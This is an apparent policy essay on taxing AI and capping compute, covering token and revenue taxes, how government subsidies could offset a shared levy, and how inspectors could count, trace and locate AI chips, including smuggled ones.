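Revenue from AI is hard to separate from other revenue. If a company adds a chatbot to its office software and raises the price of the whole package, its accounts won't show what customers paid for the chatbot. Senator Bernie Sanders would make companies separate their AI business from the rest, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The tax would then fall only on AI businesses. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* puts the threshold at $200 million in gross receipts. Separation would give the tax office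 clearer accounts, but the two businesses could still trade with each other at prices chosen to reduce the tax.

Representative Greg Casar's bill tries to address this by counting certain deals between related companies as revenue. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of this revenue, and that both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

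If a company sold all its tokens at market price, the 3% revenue tax would always exceed the 2% token tax. The token tax is higher only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. For example, if a company sells tokens worth 100 and uses another 100 itself, the revenue tax is 3, while the token tax is 4 if it also covers the tokens the company uses.

Sources differ on whether a token tax would cover a company's own use. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* describes a tax on the fair market value of tokens "processed", which would cover all tokens. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on tokens that companies "sell", which would leave out those a company uses itself.

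### Models that nobody sells

A levy on risk may most need to cover a company's own use of its models. A developer could keep its most capable model private and use it to design the next one. That use would generate no sales to tax, and even if the law covered internal tokens, someone would have to price them. The tax office could use the market price of a similar model, but the most capable model may have no close equivalent.

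Openly released models raise a similar problem, since anyone with enough chips can download one and run it without buying tokens. Casar would tax a company that deploys such a model to reduce its workforce costs. The tax office would have to work out why the company deployed it, and a company that leaves posts empty when people retire could say it hasn't replaced anyone. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find the companies that could be running models privately.

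A tax on chips or electricity reaches both kinds of use, because running a model takes chips and electricity. It would still miss small operators. A data centre can hold about 700 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each before it reaches the one-megawatt threshold in Virginia's law or Salinas's bill.

### Companies that move abroad

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that a tax on computing would send investment to other countries without slowing AI worldwide. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* names Brazil and Mexico as places where data-centre investment is already growing. Senator Mike Rounds makes the same argument in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), and would rather see AI decisions made in America than in China.

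Virginia's data center industry had long protected its tax breaks by threatening to leave, E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reports. State senators bet that the industry had fewer places to go now that other states were considering restrictions, and they got their tax. But the tax is small, lasts two years and left the equipment exemption alone, so it provides little evidence of what companies would do if a government charged 20 times as much.

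Taxing AI where people buy it would reduce companies' incentive to move abroad, because a company in Mexico would still owe tax on sales to Americans. Faivre and Cen point out that governments outside the United States already collect taxes on digital services from the seller this way. A country that tries this alone can still face retaliation. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and suggest that groups of willing countries act together.

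But a tax on sales doesn't cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only there. A levy on dangerous development therefore has to be charged on chips, computing or electricity, the bases that companies can most easily avoid by moving. ITIF's objection is much weaker against a levy that all the main AI countries charge than against one country acting alone, where it is strong, so it is a reason to want a joint levy.

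ITIF also argues that the tax would slow productivity growth, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to be only 1.4% a year until 2035. The economist Brian Albrecht agrees that a compute tax is bad for output, but in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* he concedes that it might suit someone who just wants less AI.

ITIF's other two objections apply to taxes meant to protect government revenue and jobs. It calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, whereas the average fall over 73 years has been about 0.1 points a year. It also expects no mass unemployment, since it puts at most 8% of jobs at high risk of automation. Supporters of these taxes reply that the past is a poor guide to AI. Windfall Trust, a non-profit group, considers a worst case in which tax revenue in developed countries falls by 15%.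 These arguments matter little for a levy against catastrophic risk, which could be justified even if AI created jobs.

### What a foreign government could check

Under a common levy, each government would also want to know whether the others were collecting it. The bases probably rank as follows, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Base | What outsiders could check for themselves | What they could miss |
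|---|---|---|
| Chips at sale | Deliveries recorded by foreign manufacturers and exporters | Smuggled chips and chips made at home |
| Data-centre electricity | The size of the site, its power lines and its cooling equipment | How hard the site runs, and how much of its work is AI |
| Chip-hours | The most hours possible, from the number of chips | The hours the chips actually ran |
| Company revenue | Published accounts and payments by foreign customers | The share from AI, and prices between related companies |
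| Tokens | Bills sent to foreign customers | Most use at home, and nearly all internal use |

Whether chips or electricity use is easier to check depends on the country. If a country imports its chips, the exporter also has records of them, so chips are easier to check. If it makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, outsiders may learn more from its power lines.

Chips and electricity are physical, so outsiders can estimate how much a company uses without trusting the company or the tax office. Suppose satellite photographs and grid plans show a data centre with a 1-gigawatt connection, which can supply at most 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the site uses 70% of that, a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour should raise about $61 million. If the government reports only $20 million, either the site stood idle for much of the year or somebody didn't pay. But a government that collected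 the full $61 million and returned it to the company as cheap power would pass this check.

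## How support for national AI companies would offset a levy

Cheap power is one of several ways a government could return an AI levy to the companies that pay it. Governments already support AI with tax breaks, grants, loans and subsidised computing, often because they want a national AI champion, a strong domestic developer. A common levy would require them to make computing more expensive for the companies they are trying to help. They could collect the levy in full and offset it by increasing their support for those companies.

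### What remains of 40 cents

Suppose the levy is a charge on each hour that a company uses an AI chip. It then adds this much to the cost of one more hour:

effective levy = (rate × share of activity covered × share collected) − subsidies tied to that chip-hour

The rate is in dollars per chip-hour. The share covered is below 1 if the law exempts some computing, such as university computing, and the share collected is below 1 if companies don't pay all they owe. Both shares are national averages, so a particular company may face a higher or lower levy than the formula gives.

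In the following example, an hour of compute costs $2.00, the levy is 20% and the law has no exemptions. The tax office collects 90% of what companies owe, and the government offers three subsidies.

| Item | Cents per chip-hour | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Levy of 20% on $2.00 | 40.0 | Assumed price and rate |
| Tax that companies don't pay | −4.0 | Assumed |
| Electricity at half price | −5.8 | American electricity price, assumed discount |
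| Tax credit for 10% of the hardware | −14.2 | Estimated hardware cost, assumed credit |
| Voucher for 7% of the rent | −14.0 | Assumed |
| Effective levy | 2.0 | |

The electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour comes from a cost model of a large American data centre by Epoch AI, a research group. At that price, a chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, uses about 11.7 cents of electricity an hour.

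Epoch AI estimates that data centres spend $30 billion on hardware per gigawatt of server power, or about $37,000 for a chip of this size. The cost model spreads this over the hardware's life by charging 24% of the price each year, including interest. If the chip is in use 71% of the time, as the model assumes, the hardware costs $1.42 per hour of use, and a 10% credit saves 14.2 cents per hour.

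The voucher is modest by current standards. In 2025 Shanghai offered vouchers for up to 30% of the cost of renting computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). If an hour of computing costs $2.00, Shanghai's maximum voucher would be worth 60 cents, which alone would more than cancel the levy.

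The example uses a rental price below the market rate. Completed rentals of an H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a 20% levy is about 55 cents an hour, and the same measures would offset all but about 10 cents of it. The power discount and the hardware credit don't grow with the rent, so they offset a smaller share of a percentage levy when scarce chips push rents up.

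A hardware credit also differs from the other two subsidies because it affects whether a company buys a chip, but gives the company no reason to run the chip longer after buying it. For a levy meant to slow AI development, the decision to buy is probably the more important one.

A low-interest loan from a state bank could offset as much of the levy as the tax credit. If hardware lasts five years, a yearly charge of 24% corresponds to an interest rate of about 6.4%. A loan at 2% would lower the charge to about 21% and save the company roughly 16 cents per chip-hour. An inspector would have to know what a private bank would have charged to identify the loan as a subsidy.

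### The levy on a whole data centre

The support that American data centres get today would offset much less of a 20% levy than the subsidies in the example. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, models a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life, after discounting future income. Of this, $338 million comes from state tax incentives and $61 million from a federal rule that lets companies immediately deduct the cost of equipment.

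At full capacity the data centre would initially earn nearly $200 million a month. A 20% levy would come to about $40 million a month, which would use up the value of both tax breaks in ten months.

In the model, a 5% rise in revenue makes the data centre about 8.5% more valuable. If a fall in revenue has the opposite effect, and the owner can't pass any of the levy on to customers, a 20% levy would cut the data centre's value by roughly a third, or $3.4 billion. To offset this fully, the government would have to add support worth more than eight times what the two tax breaks are worth now. Free electricity would contribute only about $440 million.

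The support would be a lot of money for one medium-sized data centre, but the treasury would be paying back what it had collected through the levy, at no net cost.

The government could also help without spending money, by letting data centres open sooner. In the model, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, so opening a year earlier is worth more than all the state tax incentives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They suggest faster reviews for data centres that meet certain conditions, which might include tax commitments. A government could therefore offset part of a levy by moving a favoured company to the front of the queue for a grid connection, without the help appearing in any budget. This works only for new sites, and only once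 for each.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private, and they are more confident in the trends than in any single figure.

### Paying for computing, for results or for the company

How much a subsidy offsets a levy depends on what a company has to do to get the subsidy. A subsidy for each unit of compute offsets the levy directly, as long as it is also paid for the next hour of compute the company uses.

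A subsidy with a ceiling may not offset a levy. In July 2026 Shanghai announced subsidies of up to 40 million yuan ($5.9 million) each for companies that lease computing power to develop AI for industry, Yicai Global (2026) reports. A company that has reached its limit would pay the whole levy on any further computing.

A government can also subsidise AI output, for example by paying developers for each token or giving customers vouchers for AI services. In Copeland's model of a carbon tax, firms that receive an output subsidy still have a reason to produce more cleanly. Similarly, AI developers would still have a reason to economise on computing.

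Suppose a developer needs one chip-hour to produce a batch of tokens. Its engineers could reduce this to 0.8 chip-hours, but their work would cost 45 cents per batch.

| Policy | Cost per batch, one chip-hour | Cost per batch, 0.8 chip-hours | Does the developer save computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | $2.00 | $2.05 | No |
| Levy of 40 cents per chip-hour | $2.40 | $2.37 | Yes |
| Levy, and 40 cents back per batch | $2.00 | $1.97 | Yes |
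| Levy, and 40 cents back per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.05 | No |

Any cut in emissions that remains after a subsidy offsets part of a carbon tax is still a benefit, because emissions cause the damage. The benefit of a cut in computing use depends on the purpose of the AI levy. If the levy is meant to make AI less dangerous, a subsidy for output could defeat most of that purpose even as computing use falls, because a model that needs less computing may be just as dangerous.

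Neither a fixed grant nor a government's purchase of shares changes the cost of another chip-hour. A company with plenty of cash already buys all the computing it expects to profit from, so a grant gives it no reason to buy more. But many AI developers would buy more if they could raise the money.

Suppose a developer has $100 million to spend on chip time at $2.00 an hour, enough for 50 million hours. With a levy of 40 cents an hour, it can afford only about 42 million. If the government gives it $20 million, it can afford 50 million again. The effective levy is still the full 40 cents, and the government can truthfully say that it doesn't subsidise computing.

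This effect is probably important for AI companies that depend on investors. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists fundraising by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic among the reasons demand for chips jumped in early 2026. Companies could presumably use government money to buy chips just as they use venture capital.

### Tax breaks in the United States

Many American subsidies for AI come through the tax system. Companies normally pay state sales tax when they buy equipment, but 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centres, according to News From The States. Sales tax exemptions are so common that Epoch AI's cost model sets the tax at zero.

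Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption alongside the new electricity tax, although the state Senate wanted to repeal the exemption, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). If the sales tax would otherwise be 6%, an assumed round figure, the exemption saves about 8.5 cents per chip-hour on the hardware in the earlier example, while the electricity tax costs about 1.5 cents. An AI company is therefore better off with both policies than it would be with neither.

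These exemptions have become expensive:

- In Virginia, data centres saved $928.6 million in sales tax in the 2023 fiscal year, and the state got back about 48 cents in other revenue for each dollar it gave up. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, takes both figures from the legislature's audit commission.
- In Texas, the exemption also covers the electricity that data centres use. It cost the state more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Pluribus News.
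- Georgia raised its estimate for the 2026 fiscal year by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. The earlier estimate must have been about $330 million.

The largest federal benefit for equipment is accelerated depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of a chip from its taxable profit sooner. Since 2025, a permanent rule has allowed companies to deduct the whole cost at once. Suppose a profitable company buys $1,000 of chips and pays tax at 21%. Deducting the whole cost immediately saves it $210. Deducting a fifth each year for five years saves $42 a year, which is worth about $188 today at 6% interest. The faster deduction is worth about $22 more, a discount of roughly 2% on the chips, or 3 cents per chip-hour.

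Headline figures for federal tax breaks are much larger. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) puts the 2025 tax breaks of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon at between $17 billion and $19 billion each, Meta's at $13.7 billion and Nvidia's at $6.8 billion. Ramzanali's figure of $75 billion is the total for these five technology companies. The sixth company is a bank, JPMorgan Chase.

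The $75 billion is a poor measure of the effective price of computing. It covers everything these companies do, including advertising and online shopping. In *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, Wamhoff and Gardner calculate savings for a similar group by comparing the tax the companies paid with 21% of their profits. This method counts the whole $210 in the example as a tax break, although the company would have saved most of it later anyway. The $75 billion still indicates how much a government can give its largest AI investors through general tax rules that don't mention AI.

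### Power and vouchers in China

Chinese support is more often tied directly to computing. Local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres if they use Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* lists Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the provinces and regions involved, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that benefit.

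These discounts are the closest thing so far to fiscal offsetting in AI. In September 2025 the central government banned certain Nvidia chips. The Chinese replacements use more electricity for the same work, so the companies' power bills rose. By early November, newspapers reported that local governments had cut the bills.

One part of the Chinese state imposed a cost on AI companies through the ban, and within about two months other parts were compensating them with discounts. They could offset a levy just as quickly. However, the ban wasn't a tax, and the discounts supported its aim by making Chinese chips more attractive.

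Computing vouchers go mostly to smaller companies. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports programmes in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and several other places, with discounts of up to 80%. Shanghai's announcement gives the lower limit of 30% for its vouchers, so 80% is probably the most generous discount, not the usual one.

Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for these vouchers in 2025. If every voucher paid 30% of the price of a $2.00 chip-hour, the money would subsidize about 140 million chip-hours, enough to run about 16,000 chips around the clock for a year. That would matter a lot to a start-up, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a single OpenAI site in Texas was running about 100,000 newer and faster chips by December 2025.

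Local officials also have their own reasons to want more computing. Sinolytics, a consultancy, counted six Chinese districts that launched subsidies within one week for users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Some offered up to 20 million yuan per recipient. According to Sinolytics, the amount of computing that companies use is becoming a measure of a district's performance. A central government that signed an agreement to restrain computing would first have to stop its districts from competing to increase it.

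The United States would have a similar problem, because states grant the sales tax exemptions. Either national government could charge the levy in good faith while states, provinces and cities that want the investment gave the money back.

### Europe, South Korea, India and the Gulf

In February 2025 the European Union announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large data centres that it calls AI gigafactories. Public money for these centres makes computing cheaper, much as a hardware credit does, but it cannot offset a levy until companies receive it, and so far none has. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that no construction had begun a year later.

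South Korea's government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. This money pays for research, training and chips, so only part of it lowers the price of a chip-hour.

India subsidises computing directly through its IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) that pays up to 40% of what start-ups and researchers spend on approved computing. For an hour of computing priced at $2.00, the maximum subsidy would be 80 cents, twice the levy in the example. In 2026 India also announced a 20-year tax holiday for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the tax holiday will probably cost India more than faster approvals would.

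A tax holiday on profits doesn't directly cancel a levy on computing, because a company that breaks even on an extra chip-hour owes no profit tax on it anyway. But investors choose where to build by comparing what they will keep after tax, so a country could use a long holiday to stay attractive to them after the levy came in.

The Gulf states often take ownership stakes in AI companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. A state that owns the company paying the levy may not need a subsidy to offset it.

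### When the taxpayer belongs to the state

Suppose a government laboratory uses 50 million chip-hours a year at $2.00 each. A 20% levy adds $20 million to its costs. Its ministry raises the laboratory's budget by $20 million, and the laboratory pays that money back to the treasury as the levy. The laboratory uses as many chip-hours as before. An inspector would find that it had paid the full rate and received no rebate.

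If the ministry refused to provide the extra money, the levy would force the laboratory to reduce its computing by about a sixth. But the government would then be choosing to do less AI research, a choice it could have made without a levy.

A government is even less likely to let a levy determine how much computing a military programme uses. It sets that amount mainly by what its rivals have, and it knows that the levy returns to its own treasury. The programme's accounts are also likely to be secret. If the government openly exempts the programme, outsiders at least know that the share of activity covered is below 1, though they may not know by how much.

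The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state enterprises in socialist economies paid little attention to prices because the government covered their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Private companies can behave in a similar way if they expect the state to rescue them.

If a national champion expects the state to cover 90% of any loss, a levy of 36 cents discourages it about as much as a levy of 3.6 cents would discourage a company without that protection. This can happen before the government has paid anything or made a written promise. The managers only have to believe that the government would never let the company fail, and inspectors cannot detect that belief by examining a budget.

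A state-owned company may respond to a levy much as a private company would if its budget is fixed and its managers lose their jobs when it loses money. Outsiders would have to judge whether the budget is really fixed, and they might not find out until the company gets into trouble.

### Support that was already there

Some of this support was not introduced in response to an AI levy, so it would be unfair to call all of it offsetting. Virginia has used tax incentives to attract data centres since the 2008 financial crisis, E&E News reports, long before it taxed their electricity. The federal depreciation rule covers many kinds of equipment, and the Chinese power discounts promote Chinese chips.

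Existing support doesn't stop a new levy from working. Suppose subsidies already lower the price of a chip-hour from $2.00 to $1.80. A levy of 40 cents then raises it to $2.20. That is still 20 cents less than companies would pay without the subsidies, but the price has risen by the full 40 cents, which gives them more reason to use less computing. To cancel the increase, the government has to provide new support or keep old support that it would otherwise have ended.

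Budgets limit new support to some extent. In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with data-centre incentives considered reducing or ending them, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Faivre and Cen mention that Ohio and Utah have moved to restrict theirs. This is good evidence that governments become less willing to pay for data centres out of ordinary revenue, but weaker evidence about what they would do with a levy, which brings in new money from the same companies. In the example with three subsidies, the government collects 36 cents per chip-hour and gives back 34, so the levy covers the support. Vietnam similarly planned to pay for its investment support fund partly from its minimum tax revenue.

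Support may also not fully offset a levy for the companies that matter most, because vouchers go mainly to small firms. Without the voucher, a large developer in the example would still face an effective levy of 16 cents, or 8% of the rent.

Sixteen cents would probably make little difference in a market like that of early 2026. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis, and customers still wanted more chips than they could find. That 65-cent increase was larger than the whole 40-cent levy. SemiAnalysis thinks that AI tools earn some users five to ten times what they cost, and that prices would have to rise much higher before demand fell.

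These prices reflect a shortage. In a shortage, chip owners might pay part of a levy out of their profits, which might discourage them from building more. The levy would have a greater effect if chips became plentiful and profits thin. But if a government wants to slow AI development with a levy, 20% may be too little even without offsetting.

### Proving that support is new

Suppose inspectors examine a country two years after the levy begins and find subsidies worth 34 cents per chip-hour. If the country was already paying 30 cents before the levy, it has offset 4 cents of it, but if it was paying nothing, it has offset nearly all of it. To distinguish these cases, the inspectors need a baseline, which is a record of the subsidies that existed before the levy.

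Even American states, which are fairly open by international standards, don't publish complete records. At least 14 don't disclose how much revenue they lose to tax breaks for data centres, according to a report by the campaign group Good Jobs First, described in Fortune (2026). Virginia publishes a total but doesn't name the companies that benefit (WYDaily, *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says*, 2025). An inspector couldn't tell from public records whether a national champion had received more help since the levy.

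Federal figures can also be hard to reconcile. In November 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Big Tech tax breaks could've funded benefits for millions, Senator Warren finds* (2025) estimated that Trump's tax law would save Alphabet $17.9 billion that year. ITEP later put all of Alphabet's federal tax breaks for 2025 at $18.4 billion. If both figures were right, everything except the new law would have saved the company only $0.5 billion, which is hard to believe because Wamhoff and Gardner found that companies including Alphabet were also using older tax breaks. The two estimates probably measure different things. If estimates can differ this much over how much tax relief was new in a single year, even for a company that publishes audited accounts, rival governments would have plenty of room to dispute such figures.

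A baseline in dollars would also mislead. The cost of Virginia's exemption rose from $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $1.6 billion in the most recent one, largely because companies bought more equipment. Comparing totals would make this growth look like new support. A better baseline would list the rules, such as an exemption from a 6% sales tax, and what each is worth per chip-hour. A new voucher or a larger power discount would then count as offsetting, but a data-centre boom under the same rules wouldn't.

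Governments would still have to choose a starting date. The American depreciation rule and China's power discounts would both count partly or wholly as new support if the base year were 2024, but neither would if it were 2026. Each government would want a date that protected its own subsidies, and if negotiations took several years, it could introduce more before that date.

Even a complete record wouldn't show what a government would have done without the levy. Greenberg Traurig notes that Virginia's lawmakers had been discussing whether to repeal the sales tax exemption and chose the electricity tax instead. Without that tax, they might have repealed the exemption, which would have cost an AI company more than the electricity tax does. Because the exemption was old, a baseline would include it and an inspector would find no new support, even though keeping it was part of the same deal as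 the tax.

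## How a country's computing power would be counted

Inspectors checking a compute cap would need to know how many AI chips the country has and whether it has more at undeclared sites, but not why its government had kept an old tax exemption. If the cap limits training runs, they would also need to know what the chips are running. Counting declared chips mostly takes access and good records, but nobody has yet built a system that two rival states would both trust to show what a chip is doing.

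### From the factory to the data centre

A count can start at the factories because there are few of them. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre that installs it.

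A register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could check it without looking at every chip. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. Sampling can't find chips that were never on the register, so inspectors would also have to compare the register with the manufacturers' production records.

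They can also compare production records with purchases of parts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much memory, packaging and advanced circuitry the leading chip designers use. If memory companies sold enough memory for 10 million chips and the designers reported 8 million, the difference would need an explanation.

Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would be enough today to control new chips, partly because nobody can yet build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. But they treat it as a technical question and don't address how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. Each country would have to let foreigners inspect its chip factories, or at least their records.

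### Estimating the stock from company accounts

No inspectorate counts AI chips yet, but Epoch AI has tried to count them from public information, which gives some idea of what outsiders can find out without access. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million chips, probably also in H100-equivalents.

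For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products. It treats 95% to 99% of this as hardware sales and divides the revenue between generations of chips, using what executives tell investors. In early 2025, for example, Nvidia said that Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, made up nearly 70% of the total. Epoch AI then divides each generation's revenue by an average price, which it takes from analysts and press reports.

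A chip count estimated from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips, which is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed how many chips the company had shipped outside China by October 2025, so the estimate can be checked.

| Shipped through October 2025, outside China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
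|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The last row counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents, roughly the ratio Epoch AI uses elsewhere. Huang's own figure for Blackwell was 6 million, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. Negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as one chip.

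This is a good result, but it is slightly weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the two figures aren't fully independent. Epoch AI took Huang's disclosure into account when it chose its price ranges for 2024 and 2025.

Amazon's chips are harder to count. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which the company designs for its own data centres. A month later Amazon said it had a little over 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8. Satellite images and company statements had suggested that two large sites in Indiana and Mississippi held about a million chips. The number elsewhere was difficult to estimate because it depended on guesses about what share of the total those two sites held.

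Google doesn't disclose how many of its own chips it has. Epoch AI estimates the number by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom, its design partner, by an estimated price per chip. It bases that price on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Epoch AI's estimate for one recent chip is about $12,000, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

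The estimates for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, vary the most. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. A fourfold disagreement would make it very hard for the US government to tell whether China was under its cap, especially as no foreign exporter has a record of these chips.

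Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its 90% ranges span about a factor of two. If a country had agreed to a cap of 1 million chips and the best outside estimate was 1 million, the true number could easily be anywhere from 700,000 to 1.4 million. An estimate this precise would reveal a country with three times its allowance, but a country that was 30% over could plausibly deny it. Inspectors with access to factory records should get a much more accurate count.

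The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the whole stock grows at that rate, 60% of it is less than a year old, so a register that covered only new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power. But if a cap stopped the growth, older, unregistered chips would remain a large share of the total for years.

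### Who owns the chips and where they are

Buyers are fairly easy to identify because there are few large ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in Chinese hands, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work would trace many of these and leave around a million unaccounted for.

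Outsiders know much less about which buildings the chips are in. Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, according to the group's documentation as reported in Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*. Epoch AI's later catalogue of very large data centres covers about 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, warns that the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds.

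Customs records offer a rough way to divide the total between countries. Epoch AI used them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can legally rent many American-designed chips in data centres abroad, so a treaty would have to specify whether those chips count towards China's cap or the host country's.

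### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how chips evade such controls. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, summarises work by two of its analysts. Their median estimate was that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but they thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although the sellers may have exaggerated.

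Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate of about 170,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. Many of the later chips were Blackwells, so the total through 2025 comes to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000, also with a wide range.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based this rate partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion, so anyone who hopes to count chips because taxes are hard to check has reason to be a little cautious about the result.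 On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by what each probably sold. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the first method and 700,000 by the second.

One of the larger cases shows how a treaty inspector might work. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own survey of the company's sites had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, a difference of about 50,000. Nobody has proved that the missing processors went to China, but someone should be able to account for them.

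Trade statistics can also reveal a gap. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It identified three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, one of which is direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

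Smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's computing power, so they hardly affect a global count, but they matter much more in a count of China's chips. By the end of 2025, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. If the median estimate of smuggling is right, an inspector who counted only those chips would have missed about a third of the country's computing power.

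Fewer chips might be smuggled under a mutual cap than under these export controls. No international register tracks the controlled chips, and selling them is legal once they are in China, so the Chinese authorities have little reason to stop the trade. A government that had agreed to a cap would at least have promised to help stop it. But if that government wanted to cheat, it could become the largest buyer of smuggled chips.

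### Checking a chip's location

One way to discover smuggling would be to check where chips are. A server at a known location could send a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could confirm that a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore isn't in Beijing. A slow reply wouldn't show where the chip is, because the network might just be busy.

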